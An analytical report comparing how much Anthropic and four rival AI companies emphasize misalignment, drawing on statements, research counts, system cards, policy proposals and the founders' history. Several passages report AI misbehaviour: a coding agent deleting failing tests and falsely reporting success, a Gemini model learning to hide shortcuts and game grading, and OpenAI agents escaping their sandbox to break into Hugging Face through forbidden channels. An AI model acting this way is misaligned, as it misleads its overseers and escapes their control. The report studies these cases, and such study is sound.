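# Why Anthropic emphasizes misalignment more than other frontier AI companies

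## What does it mean for a company to emphasize misalignment?

Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. Among them, Anthropic has a reputation for emphasizing misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend.

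People who accept that Anthropic emphasizes misalignment more than other frontier AI companies disagree about why. Some cite the founders' beliefs or the circles they came from. Others cite customers, recruiting, the company's unusual legal structure, or the publicity and favorable regulation that frightening talk might bring. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by "safety" and often have different evidence in mind when they talk about emphasis.

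### Misalignment and its neighbors

Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools) a broken program and tells it to keep going until the program passes its tests. The agent can't find the bug, so it deletes the tests that fail and reports that everything passes. The model's developers wanted working code, but their training used passing tests as a proxy and rewarded that, so the model learned to get tests to pass rather than to write working code.

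That is a small case of misalignment, and the programmer will probably notice it soon. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* uses a chess analogy to explain the large-scale case. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People checking the work of a system far more competent than they are would be in the novice's position, and if the system's goals conflicted with their interests, the consequences could be dire.

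The same agent could be involved in other kinds of harm. If a criminal asks it for software that locks up a hospital's files and it writes the software, that is misuse, meaning harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system to cause it. The developers presumably did not want the agent to comply, so something failed on their side too, but the harmful aim came from the user. If the agent honestly tries to fix the bug but misreads a date format and introduces a new bug, that is ordinary unreliability. The agent could also lead to job loss, if it fixes every bug so well that the employer dismisses the programmer, or to concentration of power, if one firm owns the only agent this good and uses it to dominate its industry or a government. In these last two cases, the system may work exactly as its developers designed it.

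Misalignment is hard to distinguish from unreliability, since nobody intends a bug either. Anthropic's essay lists unreliability alongside dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the ways AI behavior already diverges from what its creators intend. One rough test is whether the problem shrinks as the model becomes more capable. Mistakes with date formats become less frequent, but a model that has learned to satisfy the tests instead of the programmer gets better at doing so, and perhaps at concealing it. The test won't sort every case, but the distinction matters because every company with a product works on reliability. If all of that work counts as concern with misalignment, there is hardly any difference between the companies.

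People use "AI safety" to refer to the whole collection of risks, which often leads to mistaken comparisons between companies. In June 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had filed to go public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Altman was warning about a serious danger of AI, but it was concentration of power rather than misalignment. Anthropic worries about that danger as well. Its essay treats the disruption of employment, economies and the balance of power within and between nations as a separate source of risk from the "technical alignment problem", and argues that each would make the other worse.

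A company can sincerely emphasize a risk that it thinks is unlikely. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and that it did not know which. It said that if safety proved easy, it might shift some of its effort toward helping policymakers with the structural risks. It argued for working on alignment despite this uncertainty because the stakes were high and it would be hard to find out in time how difficult the problem was.

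### The five companies

Anthropic sells access to Claude, much of it to businesses. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 80% of it from usage-based sales, and that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens.

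Those stakes do not give their holders control of Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake. An entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

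OpenAI earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). It is still private and has put off a listing until 2027, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported. It too is a PBC, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its entire board. In October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%, according to the company's *Our structure*.

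Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. It is a division of Google, which belongs to the publicly traded company Alphabet and earns most of its money from advertising.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, depends almost entirely on advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Meta第三季度净利润同比增长264% 设立C类股资助AI开发* (2026). It is publicly listed, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, keeps voting control. In its results announcement for the quarter, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg calling a new model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model". By that description, Meta reached the frontier later than the other companies and has had less time to report on how such a model behaves.

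xAI makes the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which went public in June 2026. The AI segment there took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than the Starlink satellite business, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Only $538 million of that was advertising. The rest came from "solutions and infrastructure", in the breakdown given by EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), a category that takes in rented computing capacity as well as software. The ownership may change again, since SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) mentions a possible combination with Tesla.

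Treating the five companies as independent cases is a simplification. Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it, and both companies rent computing power from the owner of xAI.

### Where emphasis shows

Emphasis is a matter of proportion. A very large company may publish more papers on misalignment than a small one and still give the subject a smaller share of its attention. The total and the share can rank companies differently, and either can be the right measure, depending on the question. Both can also be measured in four quite different places.

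Leaders' statements in essays, interviews and testimony are the easiest to find and to produce, and they depend heavily on the audience. Zuckerberg used Meta's quarterly results to talk about "personal superintelligence for everyone", but an earnings release is a poor place to look for talk of risk at any company. One chief executive's essay can be compared with another's, but hardly at all with a note to investors.

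Published research requires more of a company, because it uses researchers and computing power that could go into products. But it is hard to decide which papers count as safety research. Anthropic distinguishes research that makes models behave better from research that looks for the places where those methods fail, and compares the two to a blue team and a red team. Much of the blue-team work also makes models easier to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers have long argued over whether this was "really" safety research. Anthropic has acknowledged the debate and said that it was. Leaving it out shortens the list of papers for every company, including Anthropic.

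A company can also emphasize misalignment by disclosing what it has found in its own models, usually in a system card, a report published with a new model on its abilities, tests and risks. Admitting there that the model cheated or deceived its testers is stronger evidence of emphasis than a general worry about future AI, because critics and competitors can quote the admission against the company. Legal filings can contain similar warnings, but they are weaker evidence. Franzen reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. But securities law requires a company to list its risks when it sells shares to the public, and a private company has no such duty, so finding such a warning from Anthropic and none from OpenAI would show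 very little.

Policy positions are the laws a company supports or opposes and the rules it accepts for itself. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. Such rules can address different risks. A requirement to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, however strict, is about misuse rather than misalignment.

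A company can rank high in one of these places and low in another. For example, a lab's researchers might publish constantly on deceptive models while its chief executive talks about curing diseases and its lobbyists oppose mandatory testing. Anthropic described its early motto as "show, don't tell." It had concentrated on releasing research, and wrote the essay only once public interest in AI had grown. Counting the company's papers from those years would have given a different impression of it than counting its speeches.

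### What an explanation has to explain

Any AI company has reasons to talk about misalignment, since models misbehave, users complain, and researchers find the problem interesting. This report asks why Anthropic emphasizes it more than other frontier companies do. Causes that affect all of these companies equally help explain why they discuss misalignment at all, but they can't explain why one company emphasizes it more than the others.

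Fear of extinction is a factor of this kind. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. If they all take extinction risk seriously, that cannot be what sets Anthropic apart. The statement also does not mention misalignment, and a person could sign it while thinking mainly of terrorists with AI-designed viruses.

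A factor that companies share can still help explain a difference between them if they share it to different degrees. Two people could sign the same statement about AI risk while one puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred and the other at one in four. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so that legal form alone cannot explain a difference between them, but the bodies that choose their boards differ. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An explanation based on legal structure would have to rely on a detail like this.

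The answer may also depend on which company Anthropic is compared with. Reliance on advertising distinguishes Meta from Anthropic but does little to distinguish OpenAI from it. A history of research on AI risk might instead group Google DeepMind with Anthropic, since DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg also signed the statement. With only five companies, any trait unique to Anthropic matches the emphasis perfectly, even an irrelevant one like the first letter of its name. So a proposed cause also needs some account of how it would make people at the company speak, publish or lobby differently, and some evidence that it did.

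Timing helps show what started Anthropic's emphasis on misalignment, but not what sustains it. The concern with alignment was already fully formed in the 2023 essay, when readers in the comments were still asking why Anthropic had released Claude to the public at all. Revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and about fourteen times that a year later. Purchases by large customers therefore did not start the emphasis, although the founders may have foreseen that such customers would come. Those purchases could be sustaining it now. The emphasis could also have begun as a way to stand out and turned into conviction as more people joined the company because of it.

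Several causes can also operate together, which makes each one harder to detect. Suppose the leaders' beliefs and the commercial benefit would each be enough to keep Anthropic talking about misalignment. If either one disappeared, the talk would continue, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the missing cause had never contributed.

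## Does Anthropic emphasize misalignment more than its rivals?

Anthropic emphasizes misalignment much more than Meta does, and probably more than Google DeepMind does after adjusting for Google's size. The difference from OpenAI is small, and it shrank during 2026. At xAI, Musk talks about catastrophe as readily as anyone, but very little of the available data covers the company. Most of the data measures safety work in general, so conclusions about misalignment in particular are less precise than they appear.

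### What the chief executives have said

When a podcast host asked Amodei in October 2023 for his probability of doom, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25%. According to the transcript in the newsletter Obsolete, that estimate included faults in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflicts that AI might provoke, and any other way society might fail to cope. He didn't say how much of the total was misalignment.

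Musk has put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, which is inside Amodei's range, so a reader could not tell from their estimates alone which man runs the company with the reputation for worrying about misalignment. Hassabis has declined to give a figure, saying only that the risk is not zero. None of these estimates comes from a calculation that others could repeat, so a difference of a few points would mean very little.

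Signatures on the 2023 extinction statement are also a poor test of how much a company emphasizes misalignment. Altman and Hassabis signed it along with Amodei. Musk and Zuckerberg did not, and Zuckerberg has dismissed such fears for a decade.

Altman has warned about AI at least as starkly as Amodei. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he described the worst case as "Lights out for all of us." His tone had changed by that November, when, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only risk he named was disruption to jobs. Amodei's tone was changing in the same direction. Asked again for a probability in November 2024, he said "I never liked those words" and that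 slowing down was the last thing he wanted. Both men's interviews at the end of that year contained a good deal of optimism.

Zuckerberg, by contrast, has played down the risk. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical" and compared it to worrying about plane crashes in the 1800s, before planes existed. In April 2024 he said that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to an existential risk. Obsolete reprints a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a dinner at which Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Musk was not persuaded, and said, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." The widest disagreement among the five chief executives may well be between Zuckerberg and Musk, neither of whom is connected to Anthropic.

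By September 2026, leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI were again expressing alarm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, collects several examples. Amodei wrote that alignment training needed much more work to keep up with models' growing capabilities. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI could start to move too fast for people to follow or intervene. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote more bluntly that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

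Amodei may still stand out for how often, and in how much detail, he brings up misaligned models without being asked. Quotations can't settle this, because whoever collects them picks the striking ones. Settling it would require going through all five men's essays and interviews from the same period and counting mentions of misalignment separately from mentions of misuse.

### Research papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept papers that could make AI less likely to cause large-scale accidents or to enable large-scale misuse, and assigned each of the resulting 80 papers to a single category.

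The largest category, with 31 papers, was about getting better human feedback into training. The second largest was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model is computing from its internal numbers. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 papers in this category (the study also gives the total as 19). Interpretability is relevant to misalignment because it might one day expose a deceptive model whose behavior looks fine. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the focus on interpretability might have more to do with Anthropic's own values and history than with incentives that all AI companies share.

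Papers squarely about misalignment were rare everywhere, making up 7 of the 80 papers over two and a half years. Three dealt with power-seeking, three with honesty, and one with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved in order to study them. None dealt with controlling a model that might already be misaligned. Some of the papers on human feedback also belong in this group, since they are about how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, but they share a category with work on making chatbots more helpful.

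*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025, and added Meta and Microsoft, though not xAI. It divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By that count, Google DeepMind published 969 generative AI papers of all kinds, OpenAI and Meta 64 each, and Anthropic 62.

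Anthropic almost certainly gave safety a larger share of its published research than Google DeepMind did. The five companies together published 255 papers on safety and reliability. Even if Google DeepMind had written all of them, they would make up only 26% of its 969 papers. Anthropic would need just 17 safety papers out of 62 to have a higher share, and Delaney and colleagues had found 12 on interpretability alone in a period half as long.

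Although Anthropic leads on the share, Google DeepMind published more safety papers in total, and more than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues also tracked. Google (2025) claimed over 300 papers on "AI responsibility and safety", a heading that covers much besides misalignment.

This arithmetic doesn't work for OpenAI, which had almost the same output as Anthropic. OpenAI was larger, so publishing that many papers was a bigger effort for Anthropic, but that is a point about research in general. Citations don't separate the two either. Both companies drew more citations for safety work than Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind had more than eight times Anthropic's citations overall. But Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations, compared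 with 8,127 for all of Anthropic's research. Which company leads in safety citations therefore depends on whether that paper counts as safety research.

Both counts stop before 2026, and the topics have shifted since then. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents for misalignment. In June Google DeepMind published a roadmap for AI control, meaning methods meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers in this field. In August Anthropic researchers reported on Hacker-Opus, a model they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such models from ordinary ones.

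Delaney and colleagues had doubted that companies would have much incentive to build model organisms, since the work does little for a product or its reputation. Hacker-Opus is therefore better evidence of an emphasis on misalignment than another paper on human feedback would be. OpenAI's work on monitoring is harder to interpret, because a company that lets agents write much of its code needs to know what they are doing, whatever it thinks of the long-term risk.

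### Disclosures about their own models

Pistillo and colleagues tried to establish from public documents how far AI companies have handed their own research over to AI agents. Their reference list, a rough guide to what each company discloses, includes more than 20 documents from Anthropic, about as many from OpenAI, two each from Google DeepMind and Meta, and none from xAI.

The list is not a representative sample. Apollo Research has tested monitoring tools for both Anthropic and OpenAI and presumably knows their publications best. The two companies may also be more interested in automated research than their rivals are. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is the only company that admits to problems.

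Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that cover similar ground. Anthropic issues periodic risk reports as well as system cards, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the part of the August 2026 report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that teams might accept code changes "they don't fully understand". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an outside evaluation of the model's alignment by Apollo Research. OpenAI also publishes a series of misalignment reports, each about one kind of episode. Recent ones cover the disabling of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring and covert underperformance on safety research. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models.

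Meta has also begun to publish this kind of material. Pistillo and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on the Muse Spark model, along with system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, as evidence that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior.

Google has changed the most. In April 2025, it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert on AI governance called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control and sections on testing by outsiders. Its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk includes a check on whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

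Google also disclosed a mistake in training. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but it still took them, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google had trained the model to hide misbehavior, and Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why the company does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. They also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. If Anthropic had published these findings, people would have cited them as typical of Anthropic.

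By autumn 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all caused accidents outside the companies' own systems. Pistillo and colleagues cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own investigations of their accidents. For Google they cited a Reuters story about a Wall Street Journal report, and for Meta a BBC story about the company's admission. This is weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are more forthcoming, because an author may cite a news story even when a company has published its own account.

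The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff gather evidence on about three dozen indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and existential safety, and a small panel of outside experts assigns grades based on that evidence. Anthropic had the highest overall score in both 2025 editions, with a C+ each time. OpenAI rose from a C to a C+ between editions, and Google DeepMind rose from a C- to a C. Meta and xAI stayed in the D range.

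These grades support the reputation, with some caveats. The panel works from public documents and a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer, so a company that discloses more has an advantage over one that does the same work without disclosing it. The overall grade also covers matters other than misalignment, such as whistleblower protection. In existential safety, the area closest to misalignment, no company got better than a D in either edition.

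In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the system cards and technical reports of all five companies, including xAI, from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on risks ranging from hate speech and cyberattacks to addiction. Their survey doesn't fill the gap, because they were interested in what AI does to people's minds and didn't include misalignment among their topics. The same method with keywords for misalignment would give the most direct comparison of disclosure across the five companies.

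### Policy positions

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published rules for monitoring dangers from their models and responding as the models grew more capable. Within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, their chief executives each published a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a body that could limit access to the dangerous ones.

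They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei proposed a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted a forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's plan "excellent", and Musk praised it too. Axios had heard that Zuckerberg was writing his own memo.

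Amodei's plan gives the government the most immediate power, so Anthropic is arguably still stricter than the others. But the dangers that all three proposals cite are cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are mainly risks of misuse. An agency that could block a model for helping terrorists could presumably also block one for deceiving its testers, but the proposals are poor evidence that any of the three men puts misalignment first.

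### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's response to a accident in July 2026 is the best reason to think that the gap has narrowed. While the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats this as a failure of alignment as well as security, saying that the models acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It traces the behavior to four patterns: the agents cheated to get a higher score, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels that were off limits, and took on goals from one another.

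OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published some embarrassing details. In late May, weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had noticed agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI also had software to monitor models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

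This is as plain an admission of misalignment as any company has made, but OpenAI had little choice about admitting something. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. Even after OpenAI and two independent organizations published their reports in August, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed some things. OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its coding agents is in one way better evidence that it emphasizes misalignment, because no public scandal had forced the company to publish it.

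OpenAI also paused some aspects of training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold. A pause like this costs a company far more than publishing an essay. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, and only the break-in is plainly about misalignment. The other is early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which would matter even if the model did what its users told it to.

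In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, was skeptical, pointing out that OpenAI was short of computing capacity and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed protection against misalignment alongside protection against misuse as a normal part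 of releasing a product.

OpenAI's emphasis on misalignment may not last. Altman has gone from alarm to optimism before, and most of what OpenAI did in these months followed directly from an accident. Anthropic had already made misalignment central to how it described itself by 2023, when it had no such accident to explain. The premise that Anthropic emphasizes misalignment more is therefore strongest as a claim about timing, since OpenAI now gives it similar emphasis.

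### Where the premise holds

The gap between Anthropic's emphasis on misalignment and that of its rivals varies a lot by rival, and any explanation has to account for that variation. A factor that sets Anthropic apart from Meta but not from OpenAI could explain a good part of the pattern in late 2026. Explaining earlier years also requires a factor that OpenAI lacked or had less of. The table summarizes the evidence for each rival.

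| Anthropic compared with | Speech | Research | Disclosure | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weak. Altman's warnings have been as stark as Amodei's, though less steady. | Unclear. Total output is about equal, and the ranking by citations turns on one paper. | Weak since 2026. OpenAI now publishes its own misalignment reports. | Weak. The proposals differ mainly over who enforces the rules. |
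| Google DeepMind | Unclear. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement but gives no probability. | Holds for the share of papers that concern safety, fails for the total. | Holds for 2025, weaker since the report on Gemini 4 Argon. | Weak. Amodei wants a stronger regulator, but mostly against misuse. |
| Meta | Holds. Zuckerberg has dismissed the risk since 2016. | Data thin. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. | Holds on the 2025 ratings, though Meta now publishes safety reports. | Data missing. Zuckerberg's memo was still in preparation in summer 2026. |
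| xAI | Fails on stated probability. Musk's 20% is within Amodei's range. | Data missing. Neither count includes xAI. | Holds on the 2025 ratings. Other data are missing. | Data missing, apart from Musk's praise for Hassabis's plan. |

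## Did the founders bring the concern with them from OpenAI?

Several of Anthropic's founders published research on misalignment while working at Google or OpenAI, years before they started the company. Perhaps they simply continued that research after founding Anthropic in 2021, which would explain the emphasis without any commercial or political motive. A paper from 2016 is unusually good evidence for this explanation in one respect, because it predates Anthropic and so can't have been written to promote it.

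### Papers from before Anthropic

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, were then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. One of their co-authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If its designers reward the robot for an office with no visible mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its own vision. The paper calls this reward hacking. A coding agent that deletes the tests it can't pass is an example of the same problem. Another of the paper's five problems is how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones,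 but it can't ask the office staff about every object it finds.

Amodei and Olah preferred problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and they thought that talk of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals could become needlessly speculative. They expected these problems to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy, though they did not write about extinction. The paper is therefore good evidence of an early interest in misalignment, but it doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

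By 2017 Amodei had moved to OpenAI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A person watched pairs of clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second model learned from these choices to score behavior by how likely people were to prefer it, and the system then trained to get a high score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot had learned to do backflips.

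The method could also produce the kind of failure it was meant to prevent. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on and on.

Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a step toward addressing concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives" of AI systems. Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic, were two of the six authors. Three of the others worked at DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. At this point, researchers at two companies shared the concern, not just the people who would start Anthropic.

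Amodei and Brown then helped apply the same method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarize text. The models copied whole sentences from the original. Raters scored these summaries highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' simple rules of thumb.

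The founders' papers on OpenAI's most powerful models focused on dangers other than misalignment. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote, explained that OpenAI had held back the larger versions because people might misuse them for fake news, impersonation and spam. Amodei designed and led the research on GPT-3, the much larger successor. The discussion of harms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, covers deliberate misuse, bias and energy consumption, but not misalignment.

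*Concrete Problems* suggests a reason for the omission. It had argued that systems that only give people recommendations can usually do limited harm compared with systems that act directly on the world, and GPT-3 only produced text. Another possible reason is that a large team wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei may not have had the final say on its contents. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's future founders wrote about misalignment in papers on that subject, but when they introduced a powerful new model, they wrote mostly about how people might misuse it. The practice of reporting a model's misalignment when releasing it, as Anthropic now does in its system cards, came later.

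Olah's work is the most direct link between the founders' past and the company's output. He was already known for his interpretability research at Google and OpenAI, and Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic had written most of the interpretability papers from the three leading companies. Customers or regulators seem unlikely to have led a young company to specialize in the same subject that one of its founders already worked on.

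### Why they left

The usual account is that the founders left OpenAI over safety. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. If so, their departure would show how much they cared about it.

In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that the founders who left OpenAI shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling them up was not enough without work on alignment. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left because it disliked commercialization or OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to commercialize the technology. In a 2025 interview he put more weight on trust, saying that a company's leaders have to be sincere and that working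 for insincere leaders only contributes to something bad.

*The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey, is the most detailed account. It is based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to their leaders. Some of the quarrels were about the dangers of AI. In 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people in every area) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered quitting.

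Other disagreements were about whether Altman kept his word. In 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

Much of what Hagey describes is ordinary office politics. Amodei was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He and his sister Daniela, who was also at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's president, kept Brockman off the language-model project. Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and named an executive who he said had told him this. When he then denied having named the executive, they shouted at him. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted it point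 by point.

When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. Neither condition concerned safety research, but this is perhaps weaker evidence against the safety account than it first seems. Someone who believed that the technology could be catastrophic and that the people running the company were unreliable would have a safety reason to want control, though someone who simply wanted to run things would make the same demands.

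Sutskever's testimony adds to the evidence about control. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he discussed a memo he had written for OpenAI's board in 2023. He had faulted Altman in the memo for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that the demands had seemed unfair to him, though he did not know exactly what they were. He was not a neutral witness, since he was one of the two men Amodei had not wanted in charge.

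He was no ally of Altman's either. His memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", which is close to what the Amodeis believed. However, much of his information came secondhand from another executive, and Altman rejects the description. Testifying in the same lawsuit in May 2026, Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

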